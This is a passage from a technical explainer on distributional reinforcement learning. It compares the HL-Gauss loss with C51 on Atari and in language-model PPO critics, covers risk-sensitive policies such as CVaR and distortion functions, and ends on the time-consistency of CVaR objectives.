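The strong single-sample result doesn't refute the auxiliary-task explanation, because IQN draws new quantile levels at every update. After 1,000 updates, a network with *N* = 1 has trained on 1,000 different levels, so it still gets the extra tasks, one per update. The early benefit of a larger *N* doesn't confirm the explanation either, since averaging over more samples also makes each update less noisy. The experiment does show that IQN's long-run lead over DQN doesn't require many loss terms in each update. To separate the two explanations,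 researchers needed an agent that used C51's loss without learning a return distribution.

### How HL-Gauss works

*Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) introduced a suitable loss for ordinary regression, where a network predicts a number from a list of features. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) applied it to reinforcement learning under the name HL-Gauss. The network outputs a probability for each bin, as in C51. An agent like DQN trains on one stored step as follows.

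1. For each action in the next state, average the bins of the target network's histogram, weighted by their probabilities. Take the highest of these means.
2. Multiply it by the discount factor and add the reward. This gives a single number *y*, the same kind of target that DQN uses.
3. Centre a bell curve on *y*, with a standard deviation σ that the designer has fixed.
4. Give each bin the share of the area under the curve that lies inside it.
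5. Adjust the network with the cross-entropy loss, so that its histogram for the current state and action comes closer to this target.

For a bin with centre *z*<sub>i</sub> and width *w*, the target probability is

$$p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i+w/2-y}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i-w/2-y}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the range cuts off part of the curve, the algorithm rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

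Suppose the bins are one unit wide and centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The reward is 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent predicts that the best next action will return 0 or 10 with equal probability. C51 updates the two outcomes separately, to 1 and 10. HL-Gauss first reduces them to their mean of 5, which gives *y* = 5.5. Two-Hot, a simpler method that divides the probability between the two bins nearest *y*, also uses the mean. The table uses σ = 0.75, the ratio of σ to bin width that Farebrother and colleagues chose for most experiments.

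| Method | Target histogram |
|---|---|
| C51 | 50% on 1 and 50% on 10 |
| Two-Hot | 50% on 5 and 50% on 6 |
| HL-Gauss | 41% each on 5 and 6, 9% each on 4 and 7, 0.4% each on 3 and 8 |

All three targets have a mean of 5.5, but only C51's contains the information that the return will be 1 or 10.

A network that matches the target histogram exactly also has the right mean, and a close match keeps the error in the mean small. Chang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning, extending one from Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*. When the range cuts nothing off, a simple version of it is

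$$(\hat y-y)^2\le 2\,v^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted mean, *p* and *p̂* are the target and predicted histograms, and *v* is the largest absolute value in the range. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. Widening the range from ±10 to ±100 makes the bound a hundred times looser for the same mismatch.

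### Why a histogram might be easier to fit

Imani and White compared losses on three regression datasets. In one, a network uses 385 features of a CT image to predict which part of the body it shows. Its average test error over five runs depended heavily on the loss:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.191 |
| Squared error with noise added to the targets | 0.152 |
| Squared error with a limit on gradient size | 0.148 |
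| Squared error on the mean of a softmax output | 0.127 |
| A learned mixture of bell curves | 0.180 |
| Cross-entropy with all the probability in one bin | 0.280 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.090 |

The mixture of bell curves is designed to learn the distribution, but it barely improved on squared error. Cross-entropy with a single correct bin did worse than squared error. So on this dataset, neither learning a distribution nor switching to classification was enough for a large gain. HL-Gauss also did much better than squared error at predicting bike rentals, but only slightly better at predicting the year of a song.

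Imani and White attribute the improvement to steadier gradients. For the same inner layers, they bound the size of the gradient by a common factor times one of these terms:

$$\text{squared error: } |\hat y-y|\qquad\qquad \text{histogram: } \sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

The gradient under squared error grows without limit as the prediction gets worse, while the gradient under HL-Gauss can't exceed 2. The experiments used targets scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so gradients were usually smaller under squared error, with a median of 0.0014 against 0.0305 for HL-Gauss. But they varied much more relative to their median, and training was slower and less smooth. This is consistent with gradients explaining the difference in training, but doesn't prove it, because the two losses differ in other ways too.

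### HL-Gauss against C51

Farebrother and colleagues trained versions of DQN that differed in how they learned values, using 60 Atari games and 200 million frames. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, squared error and Two-Hot. When they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded play from 17 games, HL-Gauss again beat C51, and both beat squared error, whose performance declined as training continued.

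HL-Gauss and C51 both train a histogram with cross-entropy, but C51's target contains more information about the return. If that information were the main source of the improvement, C51 should have performed better than HL-Gauss, and it did not. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that the loss may matter more to C51's success than modelling the return distribution. The comparison doesn't prove that the distribution is useless, because HL-Gauss also smooths its targets and C51 has no setting for this. An agent that learned the return distribution and smoothed it might have done better than either.

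The paper then tested HL-Gauss with much larger networks:

| Task | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, with a mixture-of-experts network for each | squared error | about 30% |
| Many Atari games or variants in one network | squared error | 1.8 to 2.1 times the performance |
| 40 Atari games in one network, from recorded play | best earlier result, which used C51 | about 45% |
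| Guessing the word in Wordle | squared error | 40% |
| Chess without search | a single correct bin | 70%, measured on the gap to the teacher |
| Picking up 17 kitchen objects in simulation | squared error | 67% |

These percentages measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared. In the chess experiment, a network learned to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, which is closer to supervised learning than to learning by trial and error. The pattern with network size is clearest in Asteroids, where performance with squared error fell significantly as the network grew to 44 million parameters, while performance with HL-Gauss rose slightly.

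Two further tests examined which part of HL-Gauss produces the gain. Training a softmax output with squared error brought no benefit on Atari, so the output layer isn't the cause. On 13 games, HL-Gauss beat Two-Hot across a wide range of σ, and the best σ stayed about the same when the number of bins changed. The researchers infer that smoothing helps the network generalise across nearby values, as well as reducing overfitting.

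### Noise and moving targets

Targets in reinforcement learning are noisy, and they change as the agent's policy and predictions change. Farebrother and colleagues tested whether HL-Gauss works better under each of these conditions.

They added random amounts to the rewards in recorded Atari play. As the noise increased, performance fell for both losses, but it fell more slowly with HL-Gauss. In the main online experiments, the games themselves were also noisy, because a quarter of the time the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When the researchers switched this off, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well on the 60 games, and both beat C51. (One figure caption reverses the finding about HL-Gauss and squared error, but the text draws its conclusion from the result as given here.)

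C51's best-known win over DQN, in 2017, came on games without that noise. In a later study, also on games without it, an agent that learned only the mean, with squared error, did better than C51. That agent used the Adam optimiser, which earlier work had found to narrow the gap between ordinary and distributional agents. So part of the 2017 gap may have come from the way DQN was optimised, rather than from the distribution or the loss function. The later study is not an exact rerun, because it used a different set of games and a different average.

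To test the effect of moving targets, the researchers first trained networks on an artificial task, assigning a number to each of a set of photographs, and repeatedly shifted all the numbers upwards, from an offset of 0 to one of 32. Networks trained with cross-entropy kept more of their ability to fit new targets than those trained with squared error. The researchers then returned to recorded Atari play and kept the policy fixed by having the agent evaluate the policy that had produced the data instead of trying to improve on it. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared.

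The results are not fully consistent. HL-Gauss had no advantage on the games without repeated actions, even though the agent's policy was still changing and so its targets were still moving. Evaluating a fixed policy removes that movement, but it also removes a step that tends to produce overestimates, in which the agent picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. Farebrother and colleagues say only that cross-entropy eases these problems without fully solving any of them.

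### Which loss trains better features?

Lyle and colleagues traced C51's advantage on two small tasks to the early layers and the softmax. That left open whether the better features came from predicting the return distribution or from the cross-entropy loss.

Farebrother and colleagues took networks trained on Atari for 200 million frames, froze everything below the last layer, and trained a new last layer. If the frozen features are good, this single layer should be enough to play well. Features from networks trained with cross-entropy led to better play, and those from HL-Gauss led to the best. So the first explanation was right that features improve, but the agent with the best features had never learned a return distribution.

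Imani and White had found no such benefit on the CT images. They swapped the features of their HL-Gauss and squared-error networks and retrained only the last layer. Squared error had a test error of 2.92 with the features from HL-Gauss, far worse than the 0.191 it had reached with its own features. HL-Gauss reached 0.203 with the features from squared error. Even when both losses used the same random features, HL-Gauss had an error of 2.61, against 9.30 for squared error. They concluded that HL-Gauss is easier to optimise but doesn't produce more useful features.

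The random-feature test is weaker evidence than it looks that HL-Gauss is easier to optimise. With frozen features, squared error trains a single weighted sum, while HL-Gauss trains 100 weighted sums and passes them through a softmax. HL-Gauss can therefore represent more functions, so it might have a lower error even if both were perfectly optimised. The disagreement about features may arise simply because the CT network learned from fixed, correct answers, whereas an Atari agent must keep fitting new targets. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may have particular benefits when targets keep changing.

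### The loss as a regulariser

A third account keeps a role for the distribution. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, split each return distribution into a lump of probability at its mean *m* and a remainder μ:

$$p(x)=(1-\epsilon)\,\delta_m(x)+\epsilon\,\mu(x)$$

Here δ<sub>m</sub> puts all its probability on *m*. If the agent learns by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, its loss for a predicted distribution *q* then becomes

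$$-\ln q(m)+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,H(\mu,q)$$

where *m* and μ describe the target and *H* is the cross-entropy. The first term pulls the prediction towards the target's mean, which has much the same effect as ordinary value learning. The second pulls it towards the rest of the distribution. Sun and colleagues call this second term a regulariser, an extra term that restrains what a network learns, and credit it with the advantage of distributional methods. They compare it with maximum-entropy methods, which reward an agent for keeping its actions varied, and argue that it encourages exploration that takes account of uncertain outcomes. They report support from experiments on Atari and simulated robots.

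The split is an approximation, because most return distributions have no lump of probability at the mean. Risky never returns its mean, so an exact split would need ε = 1, and the term for the mean would vanish. HL-Gauss uses a bell curve whose fixed shape contains no information about the game, yet it worked better than C51's learned distribution. If regularisation explains the improvement on Atari, a remainder the designer chose seems to regularise at least as well as the real one.

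### Categorical critics for language models

Language model training offers a cleaner test, because the returns can be very simple. In one common set-up, a model writes a solution to a maths problem and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic alongside the model to predict the return from every point in the text. The advantage, the actual return minus this prediction, determines how strongly PPO encourages or discourages what the model wrote next.

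*Start Classifying* (2026), a study from August, replaced the usual squared-error critic with HL-Gauss on 101 bins. PPO still used only the mean of the histogram, and the rest of the training stayed the same. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and tested it on five sets of competition problems with 256 attempts at each problem:

| Critic | Average success rate | Problems solved at least once |
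|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two bins, for success and failure | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| 101 bins, one correct | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| 101 bins, Two-Hot | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

The two-bin critic helps separate the explanations. When the return can only be 0 or 1, the probability of success determines the entire return distribution, so this critic models it exactly. Compared with squared error, it raised the share of problems solved at least once but slightly lowered the average success rate. HL-Gauss did better on both measures, so modelling the distribution can't account for all of its advantage.

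HL-Gauss also improved results elsewhere, by smaller amounts:

| Task | Model | Squared error | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.33% | 17.18% |
| Competition maths with a code tool | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.45% | 39.15% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.91% | 47.13% |

These differences are modest, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs. Some of the test sets are also small. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the rise from 63.33% to 76.67% in problems solved at least once is four more problems. The amount of smoothing also mattered. With σ at 0.012 instead of 0.009, HL-Gauss's average success rate was 17.00%, below Two-Hot's. All the models were Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

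The clearest sign of easier optimisation came from the critics' predictions. The study took partly finished answers to the 2024 AIME problems and had the model continue each one 256 times to estimate its true chance of success. The mean of the HL-Gauss histogram had a 19.4% lower Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, than the squared-error critic's prediction, even though the squared-error critic was trained to reduce that kind of error. The squared-error critic overestimated the chance of success for answers that would probably fail, so the rare successes among them received little credit. By the end of training, its average advantage was +0.23 for correct answers and −0.60 for wrong ones, compared with +0.46 and −0.47 for HL-Gauss. The study doesn't claim that this imbalance is the only cause of the performance gap.

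### Why the histogram is not a measure of risk

An HL-Gauss critic outputs a probability for each possible value, so it is tempting to compute CVaR from it. For a fixed policy, the variance of the return from a state and action has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathrm{Var}\big(R+\gamma Q(X',A')\big)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Z(X',A')\big)\big]$$

The variance of the return has two parts. One comes from the next reward, state and action, and the other from everything after that. A fully trained HL-Gauss histogram includes the first part but replaces the second with roughly σ², a number the designer chose.

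Suppose an agent walks through a door, receives no reward, and must then take Risky, with γ = 1. Risky ends the task, so its targets are the actual rewards, and its histogram has one peak at 10 and a smaller one at −20, each slightly blurred. At the door, every target is the mean of that histogram, which is 7, so the agent learns a single peak around 7. With bins one unit wide and σ = 0.75, the CVaR of this peak at α = 0.1 is about 5.8. An agent that chose by CVaR would therefore walk through the door instead of taking Safe, which gives a reward of 5, although the true CVaR behind the door is −20. With σ = 3, the estimate would fall below 2 and the agent would take Safe. But that choice would depend on the smoothing setting, and the agent would also reject a door that led to a certain 7.

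In *Start Classifying*, the histograms can look more like real distributions because PPO trains its critic on the final outcome of each answer, not on the critic's own prediction for the next word. Early in a solution, the histogram can therefore have peaks near both 0 and 1. But a squared-error critic that correctly estimated the chance of success, *p*, would provide the same information about risk, because with only two outcomes the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

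## How does a learned distribution become a cautious or a bold policy?

An agent that has learned a return distribution for every action must still reduce each distribution to a single number to rank the actions. If it uses the mean, it is risk-neutral. Economists developed two alternatives long before distributional agents existed. One changes the outcomes before averaging them, and the other changes their probabilities. Both require an actual return distribution, which an HL-Gauss histogram is not.

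### Changing the outcomes

A utility function *U* gives each return a worth, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected worth:

$$\pi(x)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(Z(x,a))\big]$$

The agent is risk-neutral if *U* is a straight line, risk-averse if *U* is concave (each extra unit of return adds less worth than the one before), and risk-seeking if *U* is convex (each extra unit adds more). Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion belongs to this family.

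Suppose losses count three times as much as gains, so a return of −20 has a utility of −60. Risky then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. Safe has 5, so the agent takes Safe.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Dabney and colleagues note that one of these axioms, independence, has troubled many researchers. Under this axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a coin flip between X and a third prospect W to a coin flip between Y and W, and likewise for any other odds.

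People often violate this axiom. In the Allais paradox, many choose a certain 1 million over a gamble that pays 1 million with probability 0.89, 5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing otherwise. Both options contain a 0.89 chance of 1 million. Removing it from both leaves a choice between a 0.11 chance of 1 million and a 0.10 chance of 5 million, and many of the same people then prefer the chance of 5 million.

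### Changing the probabilities

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari replaced the independence axiom with one that mixes returns instead of probabilities. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must keep that preference after the return at each quantile level of X and Y is averaged with the return at the same level of W. An agent that satisfies this axiom and the remaining ones leaves the returns unchanged and reweights their probabilities with a distortion function. For example, CVaR at α = 0.5 doubles the weight on the worst half of the outcomes and ignores the rest.

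The two kinds of agent can agree on one choice and disagree on a close relative of it. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's valuation of the option with Safe in it and the second is for the option with Risky:

| Choice | Utility, with losses tripled | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or Risky | 5 and 3: Safe | 5 and 4: Safe |
| A coin flip: heads pays 100, tails pays Safe or Risky | 52.5 and 51.5: Safe | 5 and 7: Risky |
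| Half of Safe or Risky, plus 10 | 12.5 and 13.5: Risky | 12.5 and 12: Safe |

The coin adds 50 to both of the utility agent's options, so it can't affect the choice. But it changes the CVaR agent's comparison. The worst half of the outcomes is now the half where the coin lands tails, so the agent compares Safe and Risky by their ordinary means. In the last row, Risky gives 15 or 0. Because it can no longer produce a loss, the utility agent switches to it. The CVaR agent's two values both halve and rise by 10, which leaves their order unchanged.

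The two routes produce different behaviour, although Dabney and colleagues describe them as fundamentally equivalent. Reward scales in reinforcement learning are often arbitrary, and multiplying every return by ten or adding 100 to each can change a utility agent's ranking but never a distortion agent's. If the utility agent uses the exponential criterion, only the multiplication can change its ranking. The distortion agent can instead abandon its own plans, which causes trouble in tasks with many steps. Before the flip in the coin example, it would plan to take Risky, but after tails it would choose Safe.

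### How IQN applies a distortion

An implicit quantile network can report the return at any quantile level, which makes distortions easy to apply. The agent draws a level τ at random, converts it to another level β(τ), and asks the network for the return there. The average over many draws is the distorted expectation:

$$Q_\beta(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U([0,1])}\big[Z_{\beta(\tau)}(x,a)\big]$$

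If β leaves every level unchanged, this is the mean. Dabney and colleagues used four other conversions, each with a setting η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(\eta,\tau)=\eta\tau$$

$$\mathrm{Wang}(\eta,\tau)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\eta\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Pow}(\eta,\tau)=\begin{cases}\tau^{1/(1+|\eta|)} & \text{if }\eta\ge 0\\ 1-(1-\tau)^{1/(1+|\eta|)} & \text{if }\eta<0\end{cases}$$

$$\mathrm{CPW}(\eta,\tau)=\frac{\tau^{\eta}}{\big(\tau^{\eta}+(1-\tau)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

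The Wang distortion, from insurance pricing, treats the level as a point on a bell curve and shifts that point by η. Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Cumulative probability weighting (CPW) comes from prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk.

Take the Wang distortion with η = −0.75. A draw of 0.5 becomes 0.23, and a draw of 0.2 becomes 0.056. Risky's loss occupies the levels up to 0.1, so a draw of 0.2 now produces the loss when it would otherwise have produced the win. Every draw up to about 0.30 ends up there, which raises the weight on the loss from 0.10 to 0.30. In general the new weight is

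$$w=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.1)-\eta\big)$$

and Risky is worth 10 − 30*w*. The agent prefers Safe once *w* exceeds one sixth, which happens when η falls below about −0.31.

| Distortion | Setting η | Weight on the loss | Value of Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 7 | Risky |
| CVaR | 0.25 | 0.40 | −2 | Safe |
| Wang | −0.75 | 0.30 | 1.1 | Safe |
| Wang | 0.75 | 0.02 | 9.4 | Risky |
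| Power | −2 | 0.27 | 1.9 | Safe |
| Power | 2 | 0.001 | almost 10 | Risky |
| CPW | 0.71 | 0.05 | 8.6 | Risky |

CPW halves the weight of the loss in this example. This is surprising because prospect theory holds that people give rare outcomes too much weight, and Dabney and colleagues chose η = 0.71 because earlier research had found that it matched human subjects best. The weight falls because IQN applies the formula to the sampled levels, which moves them away from both ends of the distribution. If we applied the formula directly to the loss's probability of 0.10, the weight would rise to about 0.17 and Risky would be worth about 5, roughly the same as Safe.

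CVaR and Wang also differ in how they treat good outcomes. Suppose a version of Risky returned 1,000 instead of 10 when it won. CVaR at α = 0.1 would value both versions at −20, because it averages only the worst tenth of outcomes. The Wang distortion at −0.75 would value the better version at about 697, because it reduces the weight of good outcomes without removing it entirely.

The distortion affects only how the agent chooses actions, both when it acts and when it picks the next action for a training target. The levels in the training loss stay uniform, so the network learns the undistorted distribution of returns under the cautious or bold policy. In Mihatsch and Neuneier's agent, by contrast, the predictions themselves were pessimistic.

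### Caution and boldness on Atari

Dabney and colleagues tested these policies on six games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. They judged each one by its average score, which does not measure how well it avoided bad results.

Even so, two risk-averse policies did much better than standard, risk-neutral IQN on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, CVaR at 0.1, did somewhat worse on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The CPW policy performed almost identically to the neutral one. The researchers had thought a risk-seeking policy might explore more, but the one they tested, a Wang distortion with η = 1.5, never beat the neutral policy and did significantly worse on three of the six games.

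It's odd that caution raised the average score on two of the six games, because no cautious agent could beat one that predicted every mean correctly and always chose the highest. So the neutral agent must have fallen short, either in its predictions or in the experience it collected. Dabney and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that risk aversion works as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games. Caution might also offset the agent's tendency to overestimate values. Results from six games aren't enough to identify the cause, or to show that caution improves average scores in general.

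### Exploring boldly to learn caution

An agent with an extreme attitude to risk needs more data because its choices depend on rare events. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) proves this for the exponential criterion. In the hardest tasks, the experience needed to identify the best policy grows exponentially with the product of the strength of the risk attitude and the largest possible return. If that product rises from 1 to 10, the lower bound on the experience needed rises about 200-fold when the permitted error is small. These tasks contain a rare success for a bold agent or a rare failure for a cautious one.

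A cautious agent therefore has to explore well. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, proposed that it should be optimistic about actions it hasn't tried much. Their agent learns distributions as C51 does and aims for the highest CVaR. Before using a distribution, it lowers the cumulative probabilities by an amount that depends on *n*, the number of times it has tried the action in that state:

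$$\tilde F(y)=\max\!\left(F(y)-\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\,0\right)\quad\text{for } y<V_{\max}$$

This moves probability from the worst returns to the highest possible return, *V*<sub>max</sub>. Suppose *V*<sub>max</sub> is 10, *c* is 0.5, and Risky loses exactly one time in ten. After 25 tries, the agent moves 0.1 of the probability, which removes the loss completely, so Risky looks like a certain 10. After 100 tries, it moves only 0.05, and the CVaR at α = 0.25 is 4, which is above the true value of −2 but already below Safe's 5. The agent would try Risky about 73 times before settling on Safe.

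This combines boldness about parametric uncertainty with caution about intrinsic uncertainty. The shift comes from a statistical inequality that limits how far observed frequencies can stray from true ones. If *c* is large enough, the estimated CVaR is, with high probability, at least as high as the true CVaR for every α at once. This guarantee applies only to evaluating a fixed policy in the tabular setting, not to searching for a better one. Keramati and colleagues also consider only policies that ignore the rewards collected so far, and such policies can be suboptimal for CVaR.

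They tested the method on a machine-replacement problem and on simulated treatments for HIV and type 1 diabetes. In all three it learned good CVaR policies faster than agents that explored by taking random actions. The diabetes test is the most convincing, because they tuned the settings on one simulated patient and then tested on three others. They also counted the episodes during learning in which a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low:

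| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The optimistic agent had roughly half as many severe episodes because it reached a good policy sooner, not because it avoided danger while exploring. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are not catastrophic.

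Temporary optimism can also help agents that learn as a team. If each of five teammates acts at random a tenth of the time, at least one of them does so on 41% of steps, which can make a good joint plan look bad. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu and Amato, 2020) extends IQN with a distortion that starts out bold and returns to neutral as random exploration declines. The paper warns that optimistic learners can mistake a lucky reward for successful cooperation. An agent that judged Risky by its upper quantiles would make that mistake because it would ignore the loss.

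### When only the best attempt counts

Luck isn't a problem when nothing is random and the agent can keep its best result. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It plays a single-player game in which each move corresponds to one multiplication and carries a penalty of 1, so a shorter game gives a faster algorithm.

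AlphaTensor plans by tree search, exploring possible sequences of moves and using a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. The network learns quantiles of the return by quantile regression, as QR-DQN does. To judge a position, AlphaTensor averages only the quantiles above 75%, whereas most agents of this kind would use the mean. Fawzi and colleagues say they do this because the game is deterministic and they mainly want the best sequence of moves they can find.

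Suppose one position leads to a return of −48 for certain, and another to −47 with probability 0.25 and −60 otherwise. The second has a mean of about −57 but an upper-quarter average of −47, so AlphaTensor would favour it. The game has no randomness, so the spread reflects the agent's uncertainty about how well it can finish. Once it has found the 47 moves, they work every time, whereas in a game of chance the −47 might be an unrepeatable fluke.

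AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2. The previous method, based on Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needed 49. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications needed for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also relied on synthetic training examples, a specialised network and games played in many equivalent forms, so these results alone don't show how much the upper quantiles contributed.

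The number of attempts matters too. Compare a method that always scores 7 with one that scores 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The second has a mean of only 0.5. But if an agent can make *N* attempts and keep the best, its expected best score is

$$10\,\big(1-0.95^{N}\big)$$

which overtakes 7 at 24 attempts and reaches 9.9 at 100. Training on the mean would push the agent towards the first method. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about language models that search for programs: an update can raise the expected reward while making an exceptional discovery less likely.

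Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, act on this by training a language model on the single problem they want to solve. They take the utility route, with a bold version of the exponential criterion:

$$J_\beta=\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

*R* is the reward for one attempt, and β is now a positive number that sets how bold the objective is. Each update weights attempts in proportion to *e*<sup>βR</sup>. If three attempts score 1 and a fourth scores 2, the fourth gets 48% of the weight at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5. As β grows, the objective approaches the maximum reward. A large β made early training unstable, and with a small β the learning signal faded once improvements became tiny, so the method adjusts β for each starting solution.

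The method made 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps, at a cost of about $500 per problem. It wrote a program for an H100 graphics chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in the competition. It also slightly improved a bound in a mathematical problem posed by Erdős. These results are not due to the objective alone, because the method's search rule also favours starting points by the best result each has led to.

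Boldness of this kind depends on being able to check the best result reliably. Anyone can verify a multiplication algorithm or time a program again. *RiskMiner* (2024) trains a search policy on an upper quantile of its reward to find formulas for predicting stock returns, but past prices provide a weaker check. The formula that scores highest on them may have done so by chance, and keeping only the best of many candidates makes this more likely.

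## Does caution at every step add up to caution over the whole episode?

When an IQN agent chooses by CVaR, it applies the same α at every step and considers only the return still to come, not what it has already won or lost. But a designer usually cares about the total return over the whole episode, and an agent that is cautious at every step can get lower returns in its worst episodes than one that sometimes gambles.

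### One coin and one choice

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of −10 or −2 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent's goal is to maximize the CVaR of its total reward at α = 0.5, which is the average of the worst half of the totals.

The gamble on its own has a CVaR of 0, so an agent that judges only the second step always takes the 4. The agent's total is then −6 or 2, with a CVaR of −6. It would get a higher CVaR by gambling after the bad coin and taking the 4 after the good one. Its total would then be −10 or 0 with probability ¼ each, or 2 with probability ½, and the worst half would average −5.

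The table lists all four fixed plans. The totals in each row are equally likely.

| After −10 | After −2 | Totals | Mean | CVaR of the total | CVaR applied at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 4 | take 4 | −6, −6, 2, 2 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| gamble | take 4 | −10, 0, 2, 2 | −1.5 | −5 | −10 |
| take 4 | gamble | −6, −6, −2, 8 | −1.5 | −6 | −6 |
| gamble | gamble | −10, −2, 0, 8 | −1 | −6 | −10 |

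An agent that forgets the coin must gamble with the same probability *p* after either result. The worst half of its totals then consists of −10 with probability *p*/4, −6 with probability (1 − *p*)/2 and −2 with probability *p*/4, so its CVaR is

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\left[-10\cdot\frac{p}{4}-6\cdot\frac{1-p}{2}-2\cdot\frac{p}{4}\right]=-6$$

whatever *p* is. To reach −5, the agent has to remember the reward it has collected so far.

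The last two columns show the difference between static and dynamic risk. A static measure assesses the total, while a dynamic measure assesses risk in a nested way across the stages (*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2024). We compute the dynamic CVaR backwards from the last step. The gamble is worth 0 at the second step, so gambling after −10 is worth −10 + 0 = −10. Taking the 4 after −2 is worth 2. The CVaR of an equal chance of −10 and 2 is −10, the figure in the second row.

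Static CVaR is not time-consistent, so a plan that is best at the start may not look best later. Before the coin lands, the agent plans to gamble if it loses 10, but if it reapplies CVaR at 0.5 after the loss, it prefers the 4. The original plan was sound, and a fixed α of 0.5 is wrong in both branches. After −10, the agent should compare averages, because the worst half of the plan's totals includes everything that can happen in that branch, and the gamble's average of 5 beats 4. After −2, the agent only has to keep the total out of the worst half.

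### Where choosing by CVaR at each step goes wrong

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, studied agents that learn return distributions and pick the action with the highest CVaR in each state, as the IQN agents of Dabney and colleagues do. They used one small task for each criterion to prove that this method can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR. The numbers below are one case that fits their conditions, with α = 0.2.

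In the task that shows the static failure, the agent receives 1 with probability 0.7 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives nothing and must choose between 0.01 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the agent takes the 0.01. The CVaR of its total reward is then 0.01. If it gambled, the total would be 0 only when both draws failed, which happens with probability 0.09, and the CVaR would be (0.2 − 0.09)/0.2 = 0.55.

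The problem here is again that α stays fixed. Memory is not the issue, because the agent can reach the choice in only one way. The agent faces the choice in only 30% of episodes, so the worst fifth of all episodes corresponds to the worst two-thirds of outcomes from that point. At α = ⅔, the gamble's CVaR is 0.55 and the agent would take it.

In the other task, the agent chooses at the start between 0.01 and the whole two-stage lottery. It has learned the lottery's full distribution, so it calculates a CVaR of 0.55 and enters. This choice is optimal for static risk but not for dynamic risk. Under the dynamic measure, the second draw is worth 0 because its zeros fill the worst fifth of outcomes. The first draw therefore has a 0.3 chance of leading to a value of 0, which is also enough to fill the worst fifth, so the whole lottery is worth 0, less than 0.01.

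### Adding a running target to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, had already shown how to optimise static CVaR by planning. They used the threshold formula for CVaR, which maximises η − *s*/α, where *s* is the average shortfall below η. If we fix η, the task is to make the average shortfall as small as possible. Ordinary planning methods can minimise an average, provided the agent knows how much it still needs. The state must therefore include a running target *g*, which starts at η and changes with each reward *r*:

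$$g'=\frac{g-r}{\gamma}$$

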